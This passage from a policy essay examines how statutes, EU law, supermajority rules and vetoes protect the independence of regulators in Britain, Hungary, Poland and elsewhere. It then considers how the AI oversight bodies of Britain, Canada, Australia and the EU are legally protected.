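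Ministers can also create a vacancy by making an agency head's position untenable. Jorge Vasconcelos, the head of Portugal's energy regulator, proposed to let electricity network charges rise by up to 16 per cent in 2007. In December 2006 the Socialist government limited the rise to 6 per cent by decree, and Vasconcelos resigned in protest. According to Ennser-Jedenastik, the government dismissed him at once to stop him from appearing before a parliamentary committee, and two weeks later, with the regulator's statute still in place, appointed an economist who had served in earlier Socialist governments.

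A government can also influence an agency through its budget, which takes longer than using appointments but is easier to explain innocently. An agency with a secure income can still lose its independence through its appointments, so protecting only one lets ministers easily use the other.

### The chair of the Competition and Markets Authority

In January 2025, Labour ministers forced out Marcus Bokkerink as chair of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) without amending its statute. Bokkerink, a former management consultant appointed under the Conservatives, was less than halfway through a five-year term. The business secretary appoints the CMA's chair and may dismiss one on grounds such as incapacity or misbehaviour, but not for disagreeing with ministers.

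The government had been pressing regulators to support growth for months before it replaced Bokkerink. In October 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told investors that the government would make its competition regulators take growth seriously. In December ministers asked regulators for proposals to increase growth. On 21 January 2025 the government announced that Doug Gurr would replace Bokkerink as interim chair for up to eighteen months. The next day the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's mission.

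Bokkerink resigned, although he could legally have refused to go. Ministers would then have had to find a lawful ground for dismissing him or ask Parliament to change the law, and either would have exposed them to a public argument about the regulator's independence. But if he had stayed, he would have had to work with ministers who controlled the CMA's budget, chose its board members and had publicly lost confidence in its leadership.

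In May 2025 the government issued a new "strategic steer", a formal but non-binding statement of its priorities, which asked the CMA to support growth and investment. The CMA promised faster and more predictable merger reviews. It is hard to tell how much the change of chair contributed to this, because the CMA had already begun to soften its approach. In December 2024 it had allowed the mobile networks Vodafone and Three to merge in return for promises about investment and prices, without making them sell any part of the business. The CMA also continued to challenge large companies after the change of chair, and in October 2025 it gave Google and Apple a special status that allows it to impose rules on their conduct.

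In January 2026 the government also proposed changing the formal rules. Independent panels decide the CMA's in-depth merger cases, and ministers wanted to give those decisions to committees of the CMA's board. This would bring merger decisions closer to the leadership that ministers appoint.

None of the standard measures would capture the events of January 2025 well. Hanretty and Koop, like Ennser-Jedenastik, tracked chief executives, and the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, stayed when its chair, Bokkerink, left. Even if they had tracked chairs, they would have missed Bokkerink, who left sixteen days after the six-month window closed. Thatcher's count would include his resignation but treat it the same as a departure for a better job. A study of party ties would find nothing unusual, because neither Bokkerink nor Gurr was known as a party politician. Ministers wanted a chair who agreed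 with them about growth, and that person did not have to belong to their party.

### Statutes or habits of restraint?

Governments' restraint seems to explain more of the difference between countries. Hanretty and Koop found that the rule of law had about twice the effect of formal independence. In Thatcher's sample, British governments appointed no publicly partisan regulators, even though no veto player could have stopped them. Thatcher found that governments mostly filled these posts the same way they had long filled other posts outside central government. British ministers chose distinguished people without public party ties, while Italian ministers chose both party loyalists and professors.

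Statutes can help explain why two agencies in the same country fare differently, which habits shared by the whole country cannot. Ennser-Jedenastik's results suggest that strict statutory rules help agency heads with opposition ties keep their jobs when their counterparts at other agencies lose theirs. A government can also strengthen a statute within a year, but nobody knows how to create a habit of restraint by law.

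However, the rule of law index is only a rough measure of restraint. It covers courts, contracts and crime as well as how ministers treat regulators, and a high score may reflect honest administration rather than agreement between rival parties. It also can't predict what ministers will do when an agency obstructs something they badly want. Britain scores well on both the rule of law and formal independence, but its government still obtained the resignation of the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. EU courts have ruled against governments that ended regulators' terms early, but they have little to decide when a regulator agrees to resign.

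## Legal protection beyond an ordinary majority: EU law, Hungary and Poland

A parliamentary majority can repeal its own country's statutes but not a European Union directive, a law that every member state must write into its own legislation. To change a directive, the European Commission must propose a new one, and the European Parliament and a large majority of the member states' governments normally have to accept it. A regulator whose independence rests on a directive therefore has veto players outside its own country, and a new government cannot remove them without leaving the EU. A country can also protect an agency at home by requiring more than an ordinary majority to change the agency's statute. Fidesz, the party that governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, did this on a large scale, and its successors have already removed part of that protection.

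### Cuts that did not last

Rangoni and Thatcher's study of telecoms and electricity regulators found that politicians attacked them in France, Germany, Italy and Spain as well as Britain between 2000 and 2020. In electricity, politicians were often reacting to prices, which rose by about a third for European households after 2008. But poor results cannot be the only reason for the attacks, because governments also took powers from telecoms regulators, often to protect a former monopoly, even though telecoms prices fell. France Télécom was still 40 per cent state-owned and employed almost 200,000 people when the French government curbed the regulator's control over its tariffs.

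No government abolished a regulator outright, although some merged theirs into larger bodies, as Labour did when Ofcom replaced Oftel. Rangoni and Thatcher list fourteen cuts or planned cuts that did not last. Governments abandoned three before they took effect, made four temporary from the start, and reversed the other seven. Over the same period regulators gained many new powers, such as policing insider trading in wholesale energy markets.

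EU law helped Italy's telecoms regulator, Agcom, regain a power less than a year after losing it. Early in 2012 the government used urgent legislation to make Telecom Italia, the former monopoly, separate its network from some of its services. This took the decision away from Agcom. The government went ahead despite objections from Agcom, Telecom Italia and the company's trade association. Agcom and the European network of telecoms regulators then turned to the Commission, which opened an infringement procedure. In such a procedure the Commission first sends the government a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes it to the EU's Court of Justice. A government that ignores the Court's ruling can be fined. When the Commission threatened to go to court, the Italian government amended the legislation and gave up the power it had taken.

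Spain resisted for longer. In 2019, four years after the Commission opened a procedure, its government gave back the power to set electricity network charges, which it had taken over about two decades earlier.

Rangoni and Thatcher also considered other reasons why so many cuts failed. Governments did not back down at similar times or cite foreign examples, as they probably would have if they had been copying each other. Regulators' European networks published statements supporting members under attack, but one official said in an interview that governments cared more about infringement procedures than about the networks' letters. When the German government took over its energy regulator's decisions on tariffs, the regulator did not resist, but the Commission still pursued the case. Legal pressure from the EU is therefore the best-supported explanation.

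The comparison has no control group, however, because both industries had detailed EU rules and all five countries were EU members for almost the whole period. A similar study of an industry without such rules would show whether cuts last longer there. Rangoni and Thatcher's lists also include more than a dozen cuts with no recorded reversal. Most of these were in Spain, where the government gained control of the telecoms and energy regulators' budgets and kept it. The study covers only formal rules, and Rangoni and Thatcher acknowledge that governments may have turned to other methods when they could not change the rules.

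Britain was an exception to the pattern. Cuts to regulators' powers were rare there anyway, and governments often gave regulators new powers before EU law required it. Ministers dropped a plan to take powers over the media back from Ofcom because the opposition and some Conservative MPs resisted it, not because of the Commission. British regulators therefore seldom needed the protection of EU law, but since Brexit they have had only domestic politics to rely on.

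### Three rulings on independence

The first of the three most important rulings concerned András Jóri, who became Hungary's data protection supervisor in 2008 for a six-year term. Hungarian law allowed early removal only on a few grounds, which SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors* lists as long incapacity, failure to declare assets, a criminal conviction and a conflict of interest. None applied to Jóri, but Viktor Orbán's Fidesz government ended his term almost three years early when it replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012. The Commission took Hungary to court under a 1995 directive that required data protection authorities to act with complete independence.

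In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the Hungarian government, holding that a state may reorganise its data protection authority but must let the person in charge finish the term unless a ground for removal that already existed in law applies. The Court reasoned that supervisors who could lose their posts at any time might start deferring to the government in advance, which it called "prior compliance". The same kind of obedience cannot be detected from survival figures for British agencies. Peers (2014) compares the ruling with two earlier cases. Germany lost one because its data protection authorities were too accountable to politicians, and Austria lost the other because its authority was part of the civil service.

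The ruling came in the year Jóri's term would have ended anyway, and he did not get his post back.

The second ruling concerned Spain, where the conservative government merged the competition authority with the regulators of telecoms, energy and several other industries in 2013. According to Rangoni and Thatcher, the plan followed a template that Telefónica, the former telecoms monopoly, had commissioned. The merger also ended the terms of the telecoms regulator's head and one board member, both appointed under the previous, Socialist government. The two went to court, and the Spanish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

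In *Ormaetxea Garai* (2016), the Court held that a state may merge its telecoms regulator into a larger body, provided that the new body is competent, independent and impartial. But the state may use the merger to end regulators' terms early only if it has rules ensuring that the dismissals do not endanger the regulator's independence. A new government in Britain could use a merger to remove the Grid Commission's chair, whereas a government in an EU country with similar rules for electricity could still carry out the merger but would have trouble removing the chair.

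In the third case, Germany left its regulator's leadership in place but took over the decisions. The government issued ordinances on how to calculate electricity and gas network charges, in such detail that the regulator had little left to decide. In *Commission v Germany* (2021) the Court held that the energy directives gave these decisions to the regulator alone. Germany argued that in a democracy officials need instructions from an elected government or parliament to make such decisions. The Court replied that democracy allows for authorities outside ministers' control, because parliament can still define their tasks and choose their leaders, and courts can review what they do. Guardiancich and Guidi noted that Germany's view may explain why its regulators score so low on formal independence. One of the officials whom Rangoni and Thatcher interviewed compared the ruling's effect in Germany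 to an earthquake. At the end of 2023 Germany changed its energy law to let the regulator decide how network charges are calculated.

The Court can protect a regulator in this way only in fields where EU law requires an independent authority. These include telecoms, energy, data protection and national enforcement of the EU's AI Act. The Court is also slow. The two Spanish regulators waited three years for its ruling.

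### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, which was enough to write a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without any other party's votes. The Fundamental Law reserved many subjects for "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or amend only by a two-thirds vote of the members present. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, counts about 35 such subjects, from the courts to taxation and family policy.

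Hungary had required a two-thirds majority for some laws since the end of communism, but Fidesz extended the requirement to ordinary policy. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's member states on constitutional law, objected in 2011 that elections would become meaningless if the winners could not change important laws by a simple majority. It accepted the two-thirds requirement for subjects such as the core of fundamental rights and judicial guarantees.

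Fidesz also gave many officials long terms. The heads of the Supreme Court, the courts' administrative office, the media authority and the new data protection authority all had nine-year terms, longer than two parliaments. The timing of an appointment could extend the party's influence further. Monika Karas, the head of the media authority, resigned in October 2021, about a year before her term ended and six months before an election that Fidesz had some reason to fear. Her successor, András Koltay, took office that December with a term running until 2030. Had Fidesz lost the election, its choice of media regulator would have remained in office throughout the new parliament and the next.

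A two-thirds rule turns a large enough opposition into a veto player. Suppose the Grid Commission's statute, at 8 on the earlier scale, is a cardinal law in a parliament of 199 members, as in Hungary, and everyone votes. A new government with 120 members, all at 2, needs another 13 votes to amend it. The founders' party, at 8, will not provide them, so the statute stays at 8. If the government has 133 members, it can move the statute to 2.

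The strength of the two-thirds rule depends on how easily one party can win 133 seats, and in Hungary this is fairly easy. The electoral system favours the largest party so heavily that Fidesz won exactly two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with about 45 per cent of the vote. Fidesz's cardinal laws would have constrained a government with a narrow majority, but one party has won two-thirds of the seats at every election since 2010.

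### What the new parliament has changed

In April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, defeated Fidesz and won a two-thirds majority of its own. According to Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026), this was the largest victory by a single party since Hungary became a democracy. Blocking a constitutional amendment required 67 votes, and Fidesz had 52 members of parliament.

Parliament adopted the Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law on 13 July, two months after the new government took office. The table shows its effect on some of the protections Fidesz left behind, as described by Gizińska in July and again in *Magyar's first 100 days in office*.

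| Inherited protection | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds laws on about 35 subjects | Ordinary laws for taxation, public finances, state assets and sales of farmland, among others |
| President Tamás Sulyok in office until 2029 | Term ended at once |
| Constitutional Court judges serve 12 years with no age limit | Nine-year terms and retirement at 70, so four of 15 judges leave, including the court's president |
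| Heads of the Supreme Court and the courts' office serve nine years | Six-year terms, with judges proposing the candidates |
| Budget Council can veto the budget | Veto abolished |

The Budget Council's veto had been a serious threat because the president may dissolve parliament if Hungary has no budget by the end of March. A council of Fidesz appointees and a president chosen by Fidesz could together have forced an election.

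Some officials left office without an amendment to remove them. The prosecutor general resigned after Magyar repeatedly called on him to go, a resignation under pressure similar to Marcus Bokkerink's in Britain. The government also shut down the Sovereignty Protection Office. CEPA's *Operation Cleansing Fire Singes Orban Allies* reports that the office had used its power to investigate foreign funding to target journalists, academics and civil society groups.

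Regulators fared differently, partly because of EU law. The Fundamental Law has a special category of "independent regulatory bodies", whose heads can issue decrees. The government's draft of the amendment, published on 22 June, would have deleted the category from January 2027 and removed the right to issue decrees. It justified this in a single sentence, which said that a revision was warranted. The Hungarian news weekly HVG pointed out that removing the right could lead to an infringement procedure. On 8 July, *A HVG cikke után a Tisza visszalép az önálló hatóságok rendeletalkotási jogának* (Domány, 2026) reported that Tisza was backing down on that point.

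The government then turned to one of these bodies, the Supervisory Authority for Regulatory Affairs, which parliament had set up in 2021 under Fidesz. Its remit includes gambling, tobacco sales and mining. At the end of August the government ordered a review of how to abolish the authority and hand its work to government-directed bodies (Népszava, *A Szabályozott Tevékenységek Felügyeleti Hatóságának megszüntetésének lehetőségét vizsgálja a kormány*, 2026). The authority replied that EU law requires a body independent of central government to carry out some of its tasks (Népszava, *Megszólalt az SZTFH, az uniós előírások miatt is független hatóságnak kell ellátnia*, 2026). A week later a minister introduced a bill to remove the authority's powers over concessions, contracts giving companies exclusive rights to run a business that the state controls (Népszava, *Elvennék a koncessziós feladatokat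 a Szabályozott Tevékenységek Felügyeleti Hatóságától*, 2026).

The two-thirds rule could not protect these bodies once Tisza had 133 votes, but EU law still made the new government hesitate, even though Fidesz had designed and staffed them. The government badly needed good relations with Brussels because Magyar was trying to release €16.4 billion in EU funds, which the EU had frozen largely over the rule of law. Orbán had less interest in pleasing the Commission, and had removed Jóri and waited for the lawsuit.

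### Poland's presidential veto

In Poland, a new majority had too few seats to override a presidential veto on its own. The Law and Justice party had governed since 2015 and lost its majority in October 2023. Donald Tusk's coalition took office that December with 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. Overriding a veto requires three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone is present. President Andrzej Duda came from Law and Justice, and Karol Nawrocki, whom the party supported, won the 2025 election to succeed him.

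The coalition also inherited many officials. Law and Justice majorities had chosen the judges of the Constitutional Tribunal. The central bank's governor, Adam Glapiński, was a former politician close to the party's leader, and his term ran until 2028. A broadcasting council whose chair came from the same political camp would serve until 2028 too. Law and Justice had also changed how members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, are chosen. European courts had found that the council was no longer independent of politicians.

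With a friendly president, the coalition could have replaced some of these people by ordinary statute. Instead it looked for ways round the veto. Law and Justice had set up a separate council to appoint the heads of public television and radio. In December 2023 the culture minister bypassed that council and dismissed the heads under company law, acting for the state as owner. President Duda then vetoed a spending bill that included money for the broadcasters. The minister put the companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them while they stayed on air. The chair of the broadcasting council refused to recognise the new managers and paid the broadcasters' share of the licence fee into a court deposit.

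The coalition did try to legislate on the judiciary. In 2024 parliament passed a bill to replace the judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, but President Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it.

The comparison with Hungary suggests that a separately elected president protects inherited office-holders better than a two-thirds rule does, at least where one party can win two-thirds of the seats. Moe and Caldwell would have expected this. But the president's veto did not stop the Polish government from acting against these office-holders. It led the government to use methods of doubtful legality, which judges and lawyers then disputed for months. Hungary's new majority changed the rules openly, by a vote. A determined government may therefore behave worse when it cannot remove a legal barrier than when it can.

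### Neutral regulators and party loyalists

These legal protections apply whether or not the person they protect is impartial. The Court of Justice did not examine the politics of Jóri or the two Spanish regulators, because EU law protected their terms whatever their views. A nine-year term and a two-thirds rule protect a party loyalist with orders to obstruct the next government as well as they protect a technical expert. Ennser-Jedenastik's research suggests the same danger, since governments more often appointed their own supporters to agencies with strong legal protection.

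The best argument for undoing such appointments is that keeping officials in office can defeat the purpose of protecting them from dismissal. Officials have fixed terms so that they can check the government without fear, and the protection no longer serves that purpose if they have persistently failed to do so and have helped to weaken the rule of law. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) takes this argument from a Venice Commission opinion on Poland published in March 2026. The Committee, a human rights organisation that had often criticised Fidesz, sets four conditions for removing such officials. The government must give clear public reasons and consult widely, the officials must not suffer disproportionate harm, and an independent procedure must choose their successors.

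Another argument concerns how the officials were appointed. The Venice Commission held in 2024, also on Poland, that people whose appointment was unconstitutional cannot claim the constitution's protection. The Helsinki Committee applies this reasoning to András Varga Zs., the president of Hungary's Supreme Court. Fidesz elected him under legislation tailored to him, although the judges' own council objected and he had never worked as an ordinary judge.

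Defenders of the Hungarian changes also say that repealing bad laws is not enough. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, argues that the obstacle is often how loyal officials use their powers, not the powers themselves. Some of the July changes also reduce the new majority's own control. The Constitutional Court's judges now choose their own president, and the court can again review tax and budget laws, which Fidesz had largely prevented it from doing.

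Sulyok, whose removal caused the most controversy, said that the democratic rule of law had come to an end in Hungary. He still signed the amendment, according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026). Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary* (2026) that the plans to remove him and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process and resembled Fidesz's own methods. Opponents also fear that if a two-thirds majority can dismiss a president in one sentence, a later one could do the same to a prosecutor general or the head of the audit office. They would rather have the government use existing removal procedures.

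Fidesz's record gives the comparison some support. In 2011 it cut short the term of András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who had criticised its judicial reforms. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Hungary had violated his rights. Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced many of them out at once. The Court of Justice ruled against the change in 2012. Tisza, whose candidate to replace Sulyok was Baka, has also ended a term early and used a retirement age.

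The Helsinki Committee responds to the demand for ordinary procedures by arguing that those procedures depended on the very people in question. The Constitutional Court decides whether to remove a president, and Fidesz had chosen its judges. A trial there would have had no deadline and, in the Committee's view, no guarantee of impartiality. The disagreement is mainly about whether the body that judges the officials is still independent. If it is, there is little excuse for dismissing them by special legislation, but if the previous government controlled that body as well, insisting on the ordinary procedure means leaving them in place.

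But the new majority itself decided that the ordinary procedure would not work, and it gained from that decision. An opinion from outside the country would have carried more weight, and Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, suggest that the government could have asked the Venice Commission for one. All three work for the Helsinki Committee. They believe that removing Sulyok could be justified, but they object that the government gave no proper reasons and allowed only five days for public comment, when Hungarian law requires at least eight. They also criticise a new rule that bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again. The rule has no obvious connection with restoring the rule of law, and Gizińska counts 22 of Fidesz's 52 members who will have to leave at the next election because of it.

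The Committee had proposed that Parliament end the terms of all Constitutional Court judges whom one party had chosen alone and keep those who had the support of both sides. The age limit of 70 instead removes only some of the first group, for a reason unrelated to how they were appointed. The Committee's test is objective and doesn't require anyone to judge each official's politics. The Committee also wanted the removed judges to be free to stand again, under new rules that gave the opposition a real say in the selection.

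This test would not work for regulators in general. One minister appoints the whole board of the Grid Commission, as ministers do at many British agencies, and nobody takes this as proof that the members are loyalists. If appointment by one side were enough to justify removal, every new government could remove the board of almost every regulator. The test is fairer where the governing party took away the opposition's say in appointments, as it did with Hungary's Constitutional Court.

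The rule in *Commission v Hungary* is the safer one for regulators, although a new government may have to put up with some of its opponents' appointees for years. This is tolerable when a regulator follows its mandate and the courts can correct it, but harder to accept when a media authority uses its licensing powers against the new government's supporters.

Giving the opposition a share in appointments would deal with the problem earlier, because neither side could fill a board with its own people. A government that fears defeat would also have less to gain from a hurried appointment like Koltay's. But an opposition with a veto can leave posts empty. For this reason, Fazekas and colleagues want the opposition to take part in choosing Hungary's constitutional judges, but with safeguards to stop it from stalling.

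## How AI oversight bodies in parliamentary democracies are protected

Unlike the regulators that governments fought over in Spain and Hungary, most public bodies that test advanced AI have no statute, and their heads have no fixed terms that a court could enforce. Ministers set up these bodies inside government departments, mostly since 2023, and can move, rename or close them without asking parliament.

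Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A body overseeing AGI would need the authority to inspect, restrict or stop its development or use. The governments of Britain, Canada and Australia founded their AI institutes without any of this authority. In the European Union, national authorities have some of it, and the European Commission has more.

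### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test new AI models for dangerous capabilities before and after their release. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it has more than a hundred technical experts. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release.

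The institute would score zero on Gilardi's index of formal independence, because it is part of a ministry. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to the Cabinet Office and divided the department's work among other ministries. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) covered the institute in one sentence, which also gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector. No statute established the institute, so ministers did not need Parliament's consent to move it. In less than three years, the institute had worked under three prime ministers, had two names and been part of two departments.

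The AI Security Institute's directors are Henry de Zoete, who once advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. No statute gives them a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissing them. In September 2026 the government named a vice-chair, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce is meant to drive the government's AI strategy and its plans for growth. Through Leung, the institute can advise people close to the prime minister, but her second role also ties her to the policy that the institute's findings might undermine.

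Even so, Labour kept the institute after taking office in 2024. When MPs questioned Burnham in November 2026, he credited Sunak with founding it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute's survival fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that political distance made no difference to closures. In February 2025, Labour replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" and announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of advanced AI in defence, and warned that weaknesses in such systems could threaten national security.

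The institute has no legal power to make a company do anything, including hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that its access has been under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents. It also does not guarantee that a company will act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does.

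### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. eWeek reported that, soon after the election, ministers told technology executives that the planned bill would also make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body. That would have moved the institute out of its department and probably given it a legal basis in statute.

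In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions, the answer restated the institute's research role, according to the same source. A year later the government had still not introduced the bill, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used it. This power does not make the institute more independent.

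In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker complained that "wait and see" had produced only partial and voluntary action (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for legislation, and the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator that could set and enforce policy.

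Sobel also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by ControlAI, a campaigning organisation. The draft text would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, and would create powers to monitor and control work that might lead to it (ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*). Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government declined to support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

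Ministers have preferred to use an existing bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said in October that ministers would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control. The bill requires essential services, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill's duties fall mainly on organisations that a dangerous model might harm, whereas an AGI oversight body would need power over the model's developer.

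On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI development might be approaching a point where it needed little or no human involvement. That day the Prime Minister's Office announced measures including a Cabinet committee on AI and a campaign for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

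These reasons for delay have little to do with the next election. British ministers seem to worry that they could lose economic growth and access to models during their own term. Moe and Caldwell's argument would instead explain a government that saw no point in building an agency its successors could abolish.

The institute needs a statute to have any power to compel or stop a developer. An ordinary majority could repeal that statute, but ministers who wanted to weaken the institute would have to defend an amendment in both Houses, whereas in July 2026 a fact sheet was enough.

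The two committees differ on how much power to delegate. Sobel's regulator would set policy as well as enforce it. The business committee wants powers to halt a deployment, but it insists that a government answerable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. On that view, independence matters most for the people who establish the facts. Ministers could overrule them, but should not be able to stop them from testing a model or publishing their findings.

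### Canada and Australia

Canada's government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the federal industry department, with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The institute has no statute of its own. Much of its research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation outside the government. This gives the scientists some distance from ministers, but it doesn't give the institute authority over companies.

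Canada came closer than Britain to passing an AI law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill introduced in 2022, would have let the minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could have named an AI and Data Commissioner to help enforce the law, but the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department, which also promoted the industry. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. If the bill had passed, the commissioner's title would have been set in law, but the law would have given the commissioner almost no protection, so a later minister could have changed the policy by appointing someone else.

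Australia's government announced its own AI institute in November 2025. It would open within the industry department in early 2026, with about 30 million Australian dollars in funding, to test AI systems and advise existing regulators. In its National AI Plan a week later, the government set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and relied on existing law.

The Australian Senate cannot protect this institute as it protected the information commissioner in 2014, because the Senate's veto applies to bills and ministers can close part of a department without one. The Senate could protect the institute this way only if a government put it into a statute, and the Senate would first have to pass that statute.

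### What Article 70 requires

The EU's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, came into force in August 2024. Article 70 required each state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI products and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. Each state also had to name a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify such products. Many states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025.

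Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Each member state must give them adequate money, staff and technical expertise, and report to the Commission on their resources every two years. The article doesn't set a minimum term for the head of an authority, limit the grounds for dismissal, or forbid ministers to give instructions.

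EU data protection law requires that supervisory authorities have "complete independence", that their members serve terms of at least four years, and that members be dismissed only for serious misconduct or when they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The Court of Justice relied on the words "complete independence" in its earlier rulings on data protection authorities. The AI Act instead takes its wording on independence from a 2019 regulation on the safety of ordinary products, which applies it to market surveillance authorities, many of which are parts of ministries.

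Article 70 may therefore protect an authority from ministers, as the energy and telecoms directives do, or it may only require officials to treat companies fairly. The history of the phrase favours the second, weaker reading. But on either reading, a government that told its authority to drop a case against a national champion would have trouble defending that instruction as impartial.

The Act requires more independence where the state is likely to be the user. Article 74 requires states to put high-risk AI used by police, border officials and courts, among others, under either a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions of independence. The drafters evidently thought that an authority close to ministers would be a poor judge of how those ministers' officials use AI.

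The European Commission can enforce Article 70 through the infringement procedure it used to make Italy return powers to its telecoms regulator. A company or citizen could also challenge a decision in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice what independence means under Article 70. The dismissed head of an authority might do the same, but would have less to rely on than András Jóri had in Hungary, because the AI Act does not guarantee a fixed term. This is an inference from the texts, and only a ruling on Article 70 itself would settle the point.

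### A German regulator and an Italian agency

A bill that the German cabinet approved in February 2026 gives most AI supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. The government nominates the regulator's president on the proposal of an advisory council drawn from both chambers of parliament. The president normally serves five years, and the government can end the term early only for an important reason. The bill also sets up an independent chamber within the regulator for the sensitive uses in Article 74 of the EU AI Act.

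The German regulator's reputation may protect its AI work, but its court victories don't automatically apply to that work. The 2021 ruling that ended ministers' control over network charges was based on the EU energy directives. A government could argue that AI supervision comes under Article 70 of the EU AI Act alone, so ministers may keep more control over it. But abolishing the regulator to get rid of its AI unit would disrupt four other industries, where companies want it to function.

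The Italian government chose agencies that answer to the prime minister. Law 132 of 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. The prime minister appoints the cybersecurity agency's director general and can dismiss them after a cabinet discussion. A coalition partner could object in that discussion, but no outside body has a veto. Financial regulators keep responsibility for AI in their own field.

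Italy's data protection authority had argued that AI supervision needed an independent body like itself. In its November 2024 comments on the draft law, the European Commission also reminded the government that the bodies supervising AI in policing, migration and the courts must be as independent as a data protection authority. The government kept its two agencies as supervisors and left the data protection authority's existing powers in place.

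A new German government that disliked its AI supervisor's decisions would have to wait for a term of office to end, find grounds for dismissal that would stand up in court, or amend a statute, while an Italian government could replace the director in a week. Both countries would have named an authority, as Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires, so to challenge Italy the Commission would have to show that control by ministers had made the agency's work biased. This would be easier after a dismissal than before one.

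An advantage of the Italian design is that the cybersecurity agency has technical staff and access to secret intelligence. An independent regulator without either might know too little to do its job well. Britain put its institute close to the centre of government for the same reasons.

### The Commission's AI Office

National authorities supervise AI systems, the products people use, while the Commission supervises the general-purpose models they are built on, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission would therefore be mainly responsible for any regulation of AGI under the Act. It supervises the models through its AI Office, which it set up by a decision in January 2024.

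Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can demand documents, access a model directly to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations.

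These are the strongest powers over developers of any body covered here, but the AI Office holds none of them in its own name. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission. It sits in the directorate-general for digital policy, the Commission appoints its head, and Article 70 does not apply to it. If commissioners told the office to treat a developer leniently, nobody could start an infringement procedure, because only the Commission can start one. A company, a member state or the European Parliament could take the Commission to court in some circumstances, but judges would be reluctant to tell it which model to investigate.

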